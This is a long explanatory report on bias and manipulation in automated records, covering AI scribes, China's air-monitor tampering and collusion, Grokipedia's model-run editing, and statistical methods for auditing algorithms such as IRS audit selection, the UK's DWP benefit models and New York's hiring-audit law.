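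One guess from a model about women's answers was about as accurate as the average answer of three to five women. An average of so few answers is imprecise. If half of all women would call a comment toxic, the average answer of four women picked at random will typically be off by 25 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 4) = 0.25). The model's guess is useful mainly because many annotation projects can't afford to ask more women.

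The models were less accurate for small groups. In a second collection of data, which recorded people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations, a model's error grew as the group became more specific and was generally larger for less common racial groups. People were also better than most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would disagree about. Letting a model reason at length sometimes made its estimates worse, because it shifted from estimating how people would react to applying a rule about what counts as toxic.

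The theory is less certain than the results because the experiment measured total bias without separating its two parts. People's errors rose when they guessed for another group, but mostly when women guessed for men and less when men guessed for women, so the parts can't reinforce each other equally in every case. Still, the practical advice seems sound. A platform that can collect only one opinion per comment should probably use a good model when the comment concerns a large group. For a small group it should ask members, because a model whose estimate of their views is wrong will repeat the same mistake on every comment.

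### A trial that would settle it

In medical notes, automated scribes probably reduce explicit doubt about patients, at least until the doctor edits the draft, but lose more of what some patients say. The patients most at risk seem to be children, people with certain speech impairments and perhaps anyone in a noisy room. It is unknown whether the racial gap in older speech recognition persists in today's notes. These conclusions come from comparing separate studies, none of which recorded the same visits both by machine and by a person and scored the results by race.

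A trial could do that. Researchers would record real visits, on video if possible, to capture what nobody said aloud. An AI scribe would draft a note for every visit. A random half of the doctors would write their own notes without seeing the draft, and the other half would edit it as usual. Reviewers would list the facts each note should contain, and raters who didn't know how a note was written would count the facts that were missing, wrong or stated with needless doubt. Ekstrom recommends including extra patients who speak other languages or use interpreters, since an ordinary sample would have too few.

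The trial might not give a simple answer. Suppose it found these invented results:

| Facts missing per note | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's own note | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| AI scribe's note | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The scribe's notes are more complete than the doctors' for both groups, so a patient in Group B would be wise to choose the scribe. But the gap between the groups is four times as large in the scribe's notes, so a health department comparing the groups could be misled more by them than by the doctors' notes.

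Much of the methodology needed to compare machine-made records with human ones already exists. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* describes a study in which specialists and an AI scribe wrote up the same 97 recorded visits and two experts scored each note, though the researchers were testing their own product. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors to three groups, two of which used AI scribes.

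Those numbers might be enough to compare omissions, which are common, but they would be far too small to compare openly doubting words. Researchers would need about 30,000 notes on each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the two notes per 1,000 that Beach and colleagues found, and more to show that a scribe had narrowed it. A large health system produces that many notes in weeks, but it would have to record the visits of doctors who don't use a scribe as well as those who do.

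## Does automation end manipulation or move it?

Greenstone and colleagues found that when China automated its air monitors, officials could no longer edit the readings, and reported PM10 rose by 35%. But the officials still had pollution targets to meet, and their cities' environmental bureaus still ran the stations, so an official who wanted a lower number could still send someone to tamper with the sensor.

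### Gauze, water and electric fans

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the particle samplers at monitoring stations to lower the readings. When the readings became too low to be believable, officials sometimes took the stuffing out until pollution rose again. InforMEA, an environmental law database, summarises a court case from the city involving an automated station that sent its data to the national monitoring centre every hour for live publication. Automatic transmission did not protect the data from a blocked inlet.

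Spraying water near a sensor can also lower its readings, because it pulls particles out of the air. Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) reported that, according to the environment ministry, mist cannons had interfered with monitoring. The ministry didn't say when this happened or how much it changed the data. Intent can be hard to prove, since cities also use these machines to clear dust.

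China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* reported that in March 2017 Zhang Wenqing, then head of the environmental protection bureau in Linfen, in the coal-producing province of Shanxi, asked an official to find ways to "beautify" the city's air data. Over the following year, people interfered with the city's six air monitoring stations nearly 100 times, according to SHINE's *North China city criticized for environmental offenses*. They expected to be paid 3,000 yuan (about $460) a month and received masks, hats, helmets and gloves to hide their identities, China Daily reported.

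They blocked inlets, sprayed sensors, aimed electric fans at the sampling ports, and switched equipment off and on at night. Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, puts the resulting false reduction at 30–50%. Sixteen people were convicted in May 2018, and Zhang was sentenced to two years in prison. Linfen put up warning signs and barred non-staff from coming within 20 metres of a station.

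That rule would not have kept out everyone involved. By then, a private firm chosen by the central government was running Linfen's stations, and some of its staff were among the 16. Ma Jun, who directs a Chinese environmental institute, said a case this severe was rare, so it's a poor guide to how much other cities cheated. But it does show that hiring an outside firm didn't stop people from tampering with the sensors.

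### Contracts for the firm that runs the monitors

The central government had hired such firms to prevent local interference. In late 2015 it divided almost all the country's cities into 12 groups and gave six firms two groups each. The firms took over nearly 1,500 stations during 2016. The ministry paid the operating costs, so a city didn't pay the firm that measured its air. Each firm also worked across several provinces, which officials hoped would keep it from getting too close to any one city.

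However, cities also ran their own monitors, mostly in industrial zones and less urban areas, and bought equipment and services for them from the same six firms. A city could reward the firm running its national stations with contracts for its own monitors. Fisman and colleagues collected 431 such contracts from 2015 to 2018 to find out whether cities did so.

Fisman and colleagues looked at pairs of cities and firms that had at least one contract in those years. Before the reform, a pair had a 12.5% chance of signing a contract in any given quarter. After it, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the firm assigned to the city than for the other five. Contracts were still uncommon overall, and when pairs that never did business were included, the corresponding rise was 1.2 points, from a starting rate of 0.9%.

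The increase came mainly from cities whose party secretary, the top local official, was 57 or younger at the national congress in March 2018. Older secretaries are rarely promoted, so they had less to gain from a good pollution record, and their cities showed no clear increase.

Next, Fisman and colleagues compared readings before and after a city's first contract with its assigned firm. Reported PM2.5 (particles up to 2.5 micrometres across) fell by about 5%, and PM10 by about 4%. A satellite-based estimate of PM2.5 around the same stations didn't change. The reasoning behind this comparison can be written as:

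reported level = true level × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of pollution that tampering hides. If the satellite estimate follows the true level, dividing the reported level by it isolates the effect of m. On that assumption, m is about 5% after a contract, far smaller than the jump when cities' data feeds went live. The contracts therefore seem to have undone only a small part of what automation achieved.

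The drop in PM2.5 after a contract was closer to 3% in quarters that were unusually wet for the city. Fisman and colleagues suspect that firms or officials were spraying water, which would have less effect when rain had already cleaned the air. But a city that hosed down its streets only to control dust would produce the same pattern.

### Was the air near the monitors really cleaner?

A city can also lower a reading by cleaning the air immediately around the station. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* that, after automation, pollution was 3.2% lower next to monitors than farther away. This also distorts the record, because the station's readings no longer represent the city's air, but nobody has falsified a reading and the neighbours do get cleaner air.

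In a discussion of Fisman and colleagues' paper, Yang objects that the satellite comparison can't distinguish tampering from reducing pollution only near the station. The satellite figure is an average over a 10-kilometre radius. If a city moved polluters from 2 kilometres away from the station to 7, the station's readings would fall but the satellite average would stay the same. Even if the city shut them down, a 5% improvement limited to the nearest 3 kilometres would lower the satellite average by less than half a percent. The study couldn't detect a change that small because its margin of error is about 3% in either direction.

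The satellite data are also coarser than the 10-kilometre figure suggests. They come in blocks roughly 55 kilometres across, which Fisman and colleagues smoothed onto a finer grid. Their appendix has a better check, using haze measurements with a resolution of 1 kilometre. After a contract, haze did not change within 10 or 5 kilometres of a station. That makes a broad clean-up unlikely, but polluters could still have moved a few streets.

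Yang's other main objection is that cities may have had innocent reasons for the contracts. A firm that already sends technicians to a city is easy to reach and may be cheaper. Fisman and colleagues reply that familiarity should build up gradually, whereas contracts rose as soon as the reform began. They also found that the effect was no larger for firms based far away, which cities presumably knew less well. Neither point rules out convenience as the reason, since a firm with technicians in town could offer a lower price from the first day.

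A better test compares these cities with others that signed contracts at the same time with one of the six firms, but not the firm running their national stations. Reported pollution fell more in cities whose contractor also ran the stations. Those cities might have chosen that firm for convenience, but that would not explain the larger drop.

Polluting factories may have benefited. After a contract, the quarterly chance of an air-pollution penalty fell by 2.7 percentage points for plants within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with plants 30–45 kilometres away. The usual chance was only 2.9%. Part of the difference came from more penalties for the distant plants, which tended to be smaller. Yang doesn't fully explain why satellites didn't show dirtier air near the stations if big factories there were escaping punishment.

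Its most striking estimate, that collusion undid 65–130% of the reform's improvement in affected cities, is much less secure than its other results. Among cities that started out more polluted, satellite-measured PM2.5 improved by about 0.56 micrograms per cubic metre less in those that gave contracts to their assigned firm. Fisman and colleagues divided this by 0.42–0.86 micrograms, another study's estimate of how much real-time monitoring had reduced pollution. The percentage therefore applies only to the more polluted cities, and it compares their loss with the benefit of an earlier program, not with the benefit of hiring the six firms.

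Yang thinks the reform may have helped even if the collusion was real, because it made manipulation more expensive. A local bureau could once tamper with its own station for nothing, but after the reform it had to award a firm a valuable contract. The firm also risked punishment. The one in Linfen was fined, blacklisted and stripped of its qualification. Yang doubts that many firms would risk a national contract for a small local one.

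There is good evidence that some cities steered their readings after 2016, but it doesn't show how often they did so by tampering. Yang suggests looking for sudden drops at night, missing data and equipment faults, and checking whether these become rarer when inspectors are visiting. Missing data can be a sign of manipulation in other countries too. Mu and colleagues found that the suspect monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days when officials had forecast bad air.

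### Facebook's Trending section

Facebook had a different reason for automating its Trending section, which listed the news topics that users were discussing. Human editors chose and described the topics, and in 2016 some editors said they had been encouraged to exclude certain conservative news sites. Facebook denied this and said it had found no evidence of "systemic bias", but that August it handed most of the work to algorithms.

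Ingram (2016), in *Why Getting Rid of Human Editors Won't Solve Facebook's Bias Problem*, reported that within days a false story about the Fox News presenter Megyn Kelly appeared in the section. Some editors were still there, but their job was to remove topics that weren't about news events, such as #lunch, which people mention every day around midday.

One false story doesn't establish an error rate or show whether the section became fairer to conservatives, and nobody seems to have measured its slant before and after the change. But the story does illustrate a drawback of relying less on editors' judgement. The discretion that let an editor bury a true story from a site she disliked also let her stop a false one. After the change, the list depended more on what people shared, so anyone who could get enough people to share a story could influence the list.

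Facebook also kept control over which posts people saw. Ingram points out that its news feed algorithm hid some kinds of posts, and a post that few people see can't trend. In 2014, after a police officer shot a Black man in Ferguson, Missouri, most users saw nothing about it in Trending, which was full of the "Ice Bucket" charity challenge. Outsiders couldn't tell whether users preferred the challenge or the feed had shown them more of it.

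### Grokipedia

Elon Musk went further with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, his company xAI's language model. The Engadget article *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* reported that Musk considered Wikipedia too liberal and promised a "massive improvement" on it. Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, called Musk's claims about the site "factually incorrect".

Grokipedia opened in October 2025 with 885,279 articles. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that 56% of the articles in its sample were adapted from Wikipedia under its free licence, and that these were on average 90% similar to the originals. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reported that the heavily rewritten articles were often about more sensitive topics. An average over the whole encyclopedia could therefore make Grokipedia look more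 similar to Wikipedia than it is on those topics.

Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them were rated reliable. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that it cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Those are tiny numbers for an encyclopedia of Grokipedia's size. The reliability ratings came partly from Wikipedia's editors, whom a critic of Wikipedia is unlikely to accept as neutral.

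Researchers disagree about whether Grokipedia relies on academic sources more than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that it does, while *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that it relies on them less in every subject area. The two studies may have classified sources differently or looked at different articles. *Epistemic Substitution* also found that company and commercial sources made up 19% of Grokipedia's citations in science and technology, compared with 11% of Wikipedia's.

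The early comparisons of political slant were small. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, describe two, which covered 6 and 395 pairs of articles. Both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects in a left-leaning way, but Grokipedia was modestly and consistently to the right of Wikipedia. The paper's own audit covered 1,394 pairs.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's. For each sentence, a language model estimated the probability that the writer supported conservatives and the probability that the writer supported liberals. An article's lean is the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences. In February 2026, Grokipedia's article leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans but only 53% of 590 Democrats.

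By November they had 1,614 politicians, and for 1,022 of them they also had a score based on votes in Congress. The scores run from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. They estimated the difference between the two encyclopedias as:

Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

| Politician's voting score | Difference in lean |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (liberal) | −0.05 (further left) |
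| −0.3 | 0.00 |
| 0 (centre) | +0.07 (further right) |
| +0.5 (conservative) | +0.18 (further right) |

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum without favouring a party. The formula only partly supports this. Liberals move left and conservatives move right, but a politician in the exact centre also moves right, and a conservative moves almost four times as far as an equally committed liberal.

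It's also unclear how much of the difference is bias. Wikipedia reports neutrally that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law banning most abortions. Grokipedia's version starts with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". That phrase alone raised the estimated probability that the author was conservative from almost 0 to almost 1, yet DeWine's opponents might agree that the description is true. The software can't distinguish an author who takes DeWine's side from one who describes his views in more detail.

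Koch and Posztos looked for signs that Musk had used the encyclopedia to help particular candidates. They compared articles on 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent at least $100,000 with articles on 31 in similarly contested races where it hadn't. The articles on the first group leaned slightly further right, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With so few politicians, the test could have missed a small advantage, though probably not a large one. The test also can't show whether xAI tuned the model to be more conservative in general.

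### Edits without editors

Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia, but Grok decides whether to accept them. Some suggestions were spam or attempts to slant an article (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*). In the first few months, Grok typically decided on a suggestion in about three minutes. Grok was also proposing changes to its own articles, and CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that Grok was increasingly both author and reviewer.

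In DiResta and Robertson's sample of 34,519 pages, 13 people had made 42.6% of the suggestions that humans sent to Grok. They may all have been conscientious, but a group with an agenda could have done the same, and would have needed to persuade only one reviewer.

The decisions stopped on 24 April 2026, and 13,002 suggestions were waiting by August. The public record of earlier decisions had also changed. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, the site listed many previously accepted edits as rejected, though some still seemed to be in the articles. An archived copy of the log shows ten approved edits to the actress Prunella Scales's page, but the live site listed nine of them as rejected. This looks like a software fault. The rewrite had changed the passages the edits were attached to, so the site could no longer find them. Even so, the log is unreliable evidence for anyone investigating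 deliberate steering.

Updates resumed in late September, according to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Wikipedia's 700-word article had none. A second Grokipedia article merged his career with that of a baseball player with the same name. One biography is a tiny sample, and Adair also thinks Grok is good at finding obscure details that Wikipedia lacks.

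Wikipedia has political biases of its own, but its readers can see who changed an article, what they changed and how others objected. Koch and Posztos cite earlier research that found Wikipedia articles with more revisions tend to be less biased. Grokipedia replaced arguments among editors with the output of one model, and the company that owns the model can change it.

### Who can still reach the record

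Tampering with sensors is hard work. The Linfen scheme needed disguises, monthly pay and nearly 100 visits to cover six stations for a year, and it involved enough people that it was hard to keep secret. Someone at a company that owns a language model could slant thousands of articles without editing any of them, by changing the model's instructions or its list of trusted sources. A researcher can do something similar on a smaller scale by trying several models and keeping the one that gives the most convenient answers.

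Automation therefore reduces manipulation only if whoever runs the system wants accurate records. Even a ministry that wants them still depends on whoever maintains the sensors. Fisman and colleagues suggest that the ministry could have barred the six firms from taking other contracts in the cities they monitored, though fewer firms might then have bid for the monitoring work.

An independent second measurement makes manipulation easier to catch, whoever is responsible. Satellites provided one in China, and household surveys did in Colombia. But the second measurement isn't independent if it is built from the first. Fisman and colleagues rejected a more detailed set of pollution estimates for this reason. Its makers had used machine learning to combine satellite images with readings from the ground stations, so a blocked sensor could have lowered those estimates too.

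Grokipedia and Wikipedia often fail this test because an error that Grok copied from Wikipedia will appear in both. Chatbots may not provide an independent check either. By March 2026, ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times and Wikipedia about 25 million times, according to an analysis quoted by DiResta and Robertson.

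## Can bias be found in a system that is already running?

Satellites could check China's air monitors because they were already measuring the same air. Most automated records have no such independent measurement. Once a hospital replaces its typists with an AI scribe, it no longer has typists' notes to compare with the AI's. A careful hospital would run both for a few months before switching, but that comparison goes out of date as the vendor updates the software and new kinds of patients arrive.

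An agency may also see results only for the cases its software acted on. Suppose fraud software reads 1,000 benefit claims from older people and 1,000 from younger people, and 50 claims in each group are false. It flags 50 of the older people's claims, of which 40 are false, and 25 of the younger people's, of which 20 are false. Investigators confirm 80% of the flags in each group, so the software looks fair. But the agency's files show twice as much fraud among older people, although the true rates are equal. The files count the 30 false claims that the software missed among younger people as honest, because nobody investigated them.

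Often an agency doesn't know who belongs to which group. US tax returns don't ask about race, for example, so the IRS can't simply look up how often it audits Black taxpayers.

### Entering a sample again

The most direct test is to have people redo some of the records. An auditor draws a random sample from everything the machine produced, including records nobody complained about. People then re-enter each one from the original recording, payslip or letter, without seeing the machine's version. Finally, the auditor counts missed cases and false positives separately for each group.

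Maxim Topaz, who studies AI scribes at Columbia University, gives medical practices similar advice in an interview for *Are AI scribes safe?* (Shryock, 2025). He says they should regularly compare a varied sample of notes with what people said in the room and track accuracy by group. He also suggests asking patients whether the note is right and giving clinicians an easy way to report errors. Error reports take little effort to collect, but they include only the errors somebody noticed. If doctors read some patients' notes more carefully, those notes will seem to contain more mistakes.

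Re-entry depends on the material people work from. If a hospital deletes its recordings once the doctor has signed the notes, an auditor has little to check the notes against. Ordinary clinical notes are a poor substitute. Topaz says his research found that human clinicians failed to document about half the problems patients raised aloud. Re-entry also can't find people who were never entered in the database.

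### How many records to check

In the example of two patient groups at the start, the machine got 2.6% of Group A's records wrong and 6.6% of Group B's. An auditor who checks too few records can't distinguish such a gap from luck. By convention, she might accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting one that does. The number of records she needs from each group is roughly:

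n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0253 + 0.0616) / 0.04², or about 430 records per group. With only 100 from each, she would miss the gap nearly three times in four, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the error rates are equal.

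This takes longer when one group is small. If Group B supplies 5% of all records, a simple random sample needs about 8,500 records to include 430 from Group B. About 8,100 would then come from Group A, far more than she needs. Because the estimate for Group A would be more precise, she could stop at around 6,200 records in total, but it is much faster to draw 430 from each group separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. At ten minutes a record, the stratified sample would take about 140 hours and the simple one more than 1,000.

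A stratified sample overrepresents the small group, so she has to weight each group's error rate by its actual share to get the overall rate, which is 0.95 × 2.6% + 0.05 × 6.6% = 2.8%. Averaging the two groups equally would give 4.6%.

Choosing the right error to look for also saves work. The machine's real problem was that it missed 25% of true cases in Group B and only 5% in Group A. An auditor would need about 46 true cases per group to detect that gap. A fifth of each group has the condition, so she would need about 230 records from each. If only 2% had it, she would need about 2,300 from each.

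### Changing one detail

An investigator can also test the software with invented cases, as Joe Collier did at St George's. The investigator writes realistic cases, copies each one, changes only the name, voice or date of birth, and runs both copies. For example, she might submit 1,000 benefit applications under an English surname and again under a Nigerian one. Suppose the software treats both copies alike in 960 pairs, flags only the application with the Nigerian surname in 30, and flags only the one with the English surname in 10. If surnames made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about twice in a thousand tests.

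Software built on a language model may answer differently when it gets the same case twice, so the tester should also run some pairs of identical cases to measure how often this happens. If 4% of those pairs disagree, 40 mismatches in 1,000 test pairs are normal, but it still isn't normal for 30 of them to favor one group and 10 the other.

This test doesn't require data on anyone's real race or age, because the investigator makes up the applicants. But she needs permission to run cases through the system, or an owner willing to give her access to it, as Amsterdam was with its welfare model.

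A tester who compares two copies of a case that differ in only one trait can miss indirect bias. A hiring program that marks down long commutes will treat both copies the same, even if it rejects far more Black applicants in a segregated city. The seven-voice test of AI scribes likewise missed differences in vocabulary. Some changes also make the case implausible. If the tester makes the mother of a newborn 70 years old, the software may flag the odd combination, and the tester would learn nothing about how it treats older people.

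### Comparing the cases that the software flagged

An agency that investigates flagged claims can compare how often investigators confirm the flags in each group. If they confirm 80% for one group and 50% for another, the software may be flagging the second group on weaker evidence. The agency already has most of the data it needs for this test.

Comparing how often investigators confirm flagged claims from different groups can make a fair system look biased. Suppose software flags every claim with at least a 50% chance of being false, whoever made it. If half the flagged claims from older people have a 90% chance of being false and the other half have a 60% chance, investigators will confirm 75% of them. If only a tenth of the flagged claims from younger people have a 90% chance and the rest have a 60% chance, investigators will confirm 63%. Younger people then seem to be treated worse,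 although the cutoff is the same for everyone. The comparison can also miss real bias. If the software uses a lower cutoff for one group, weak cases will be flagged in that group, but a large number of near-certain cases can keep its confirmation rate high.

Investigators can add a bias of their own by looking harder at some people, which produces more confirmed fraud among them.

To find what the software missed, the agency has to investigate some unflagged claims at random. In the earlier example, about 1% of older people's unflagged claims were false and about 3% of younger people's. At those rates, the agency would need about 770 investigations in each group to detect the difference reliably, and nearly all of them would trouble an honest claimant.

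### Other instruments and later changes

An auditor can sometimes compare a record with a source that the system never used. A hospital could check the medicines in an AI scribe's notes against a pharmacy's list of what patients collected. If the notes omit 3% of the medicines for English speakers and 9% for patients with interpreters, something is probably going wrong in the interpreted visits. The pharmacy list is also incomplete, because some patients never collect a prescription or collect it elsewhere. The auditor also has to match the two sets of records, and matching software makes more errors with some groups' names.

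Even a good check can soon be out of date. In the example above, Group B supplied 5% of records, and 2.8% of all records were wrong. Suppose the overall error rate later rises to just over 3%. Group B may have grown to 15% of patients while the software got no worse for anyone (3.2%), or an update may have doubled Group B's error rate while its share stayed the same (3.1%). The hospital has to track both the mix of patients and the error rate in each group to know which has happened.

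The organization using the system can run the same set of test recordings after every update, which quickly reveals changes in the software but not in the patients. It should also keep re-entering a few new records. At 40 per group each month, collecting 430 per group would take almost 11 months, and the vendor might have replaced the software by then. Monitoring on that scale catches a sudden collapse in accuracy much sooner than a gap of a few points. Topaz recommends that the vendor's contract require regular accuracy reports by group, which would spread the cost over many customers.

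### Guessing race from a name and address

When nobody has recorded race, researchers often estimate it. The usual method combines census figures on who has a surname with figures on who lives in an area:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black, and a Black person is three times as likely as anyone else to live in a certain neighbourhood. The relative weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for being Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for not being Black. A person with that surname living there therefore has a 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6) = 67% probability of being Black.

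The method can be accurate on average and still distort the gap an auditor wants to measure. If a machine gets 10% of Black people's records wrong and 5% of everyone else's, its error rate is 9% among 1,000 people who each have an 80% probability of being Black, and 6% among 1,000 people who each have a 20% probability. Comparing these two groups shows a gap of 3 percentage points, although the true gap is 5.

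One approach counts each person partly in both groups, in proportion to the probability that they belong to each. It gives error rates of 8.4% for Black people and 6.6% for others. The gap is only 1.8 points because each average includes many people from the other group. Another approach measures how fast the error rate rises with the probability that a person is Black. It rises by 3 points as that probability goes up by 60 points, which is equivalent to a rise of 5 points between 0% and 100%.

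The second approach gets the right answer here but can overshoot. Suppose clinics in mostly Black areas are noisier, which raises the error rate for everyone there. In the first set, the machine now gets 11% of Black people's records wrong and 8% of others'. In the second set, the rates are 8% and 5%.

| Gap in error rates, in percentage points | Race alone matters | Area matters too |
|---|---|---|
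| True gap | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Estimate from weighted averages | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Estimate from the rise in errors | 5.0 | 8.0 |

The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black must have an error rate at least as high as those who are not. Second, within each race, the error rate must not fall as that probability rises. An auditor can test both conditions with even a modest sample of people who have stated their race.

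### Tax audits in the United States

Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues used this pair of estimates in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023) to examine about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and roughly 780,000 audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS didn't use race to choose whom to audit, but it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The researchers tested their assumptions on voters in North Carolina, where people state their race when they register.

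Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. For the same tax year, *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) had already found a spike in audits of people with almost no income. Leaving out audit projects aimed specifically at eligibility for the credit lowered the audit rate at the spike from about 1.2% to 0.7%.

Elzayn and colleagues also simulated other ways of choosing which claimants of the credit to audit. They used the IRS's random audits to learn what auditing people it hadn't singled out would have found. Choosing the people likely to have underpaid the most would not have led to more audits of Black taxpayers, but trying to avoid audits that find nothing, or pursuing wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, tended to do so. So a goal that sounded neutral could produce the gap even without data on race.

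In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told a senator that the agency's initial research supported the finding. That September he said the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits of people claiming this and certain other credits. This would spare many people an audit, but halving everyone's audit rate would leave the ratio between the groups unchanged. Researchers would have to repeat the estimate on later returns to find out whether the gap had narrowed.

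### Britain's benefit models

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. Staff review each flagged request. In a letter to MPs, DWP said that over three years the model had led staff to reject around 7,000 requests, directly saving less than £5 million. The 7,000 figure leaves out people the model flagged but staff cleared, the group a bias audit most needs to count.

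Official statements about the model's fairness have been hard to reconcile. In 2024 DWP told Parliament that its checks for bias had "not identified any areas of concern", according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. But UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that the department was running a weekly fairness analysis because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents on the advances model and several pilot tools, and its *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* lists disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. A difference in how often a model flags two groups is a good reason to check whether it makes more mistakes about one of them, but doesn't prove that it does.

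DWP now publishes its own assessment, *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), which covers a year in which the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. The department weighs the statistical results against the amount of fraud, the safeguards and any delay to payments, and judges whether the model is still "reasonable and proportionate". Publishing the statistics lets outsiders disagree with that judgement, but the department still makes it about a model it runs itself.

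In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, what share investigators had upheld, and how both figures varied by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of the rates but stated that DWP doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation".

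On 19 November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the DWP was testing a model to select claims for Targeted Case Reviews, with staff making all the decisions. According to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, these reviews check whether people are getting the right amount, and some turn out to be getting too little. A review isn't a fraud investigation, so the test doesn't contradict the October answer. But an MP who read only that answer could easily have concluded that AI had no part in choosing whom to check.

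The test could produce unusually good evidence if DWP let the model select some claims, drew others at random, and gave both to reviewers who didn't know which were which. The department would then know how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group and how often it missed errors. If it reviews only the model's choices, it will find the wrong flags but not the missed errors.

### New York's hiring audits

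Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law of this kind for commercial products.

For each race and sex, the auditor calculates the share of people the tool selects, or scores above the median, and divides that by the share for the most successful group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a problem, but the city lets employers use a tool whatever its ratio.

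An impact ratio compares outcomes between groups and doesn't measure how often a tool makes errors. The ratio could be 1 even if the tool misread half the CVs in every group, and it could fall below 0.8 even if the tool recorded everyone's qualifications correctly, because the groups applying might have different qualifications.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found 116 by November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Some of the others may have broken the law, but employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers their tools.

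About 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. The true number could be higher, because 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this mattered, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if every unidentified applicant belonged to it:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

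Here x is the number of unidentified applicants. If there were 50 in the example above, the women's selection rate could be from 40/150 (27%) to 90/150 (60%). With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.2. An employer could narrow the range by disclosing how many of the 50 the tool had selected.

In the worst case, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. That case is unrealistic because the unidentified applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the identified applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

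An employer with too little data of its own can base its audit on results pooled from other companies, so the published audit may include few or none of its own applicants. Auditors can also use test data, and some filled it with randomly generated scores, which contain no information about how the tool treats anyone.

The city did little to catch bad audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a state comptroller's review of enforcement up to June 2025. City staff examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible.

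The department agreed to most of the recommended changes and has since gained money, staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement should produce more and better audits, but the law would still require only selection rates and impact ratios, so nobody would have to check whether a tool had read an applicant's CV correctly.

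### Sensitive data in Europe

European agencies have legal difficulty measuring bias by ethnicity, religion or health, because data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for companies that develop high-risk systems, but the exception didn't cover town halls that used those systems or developers of systems that weren't high-risk.

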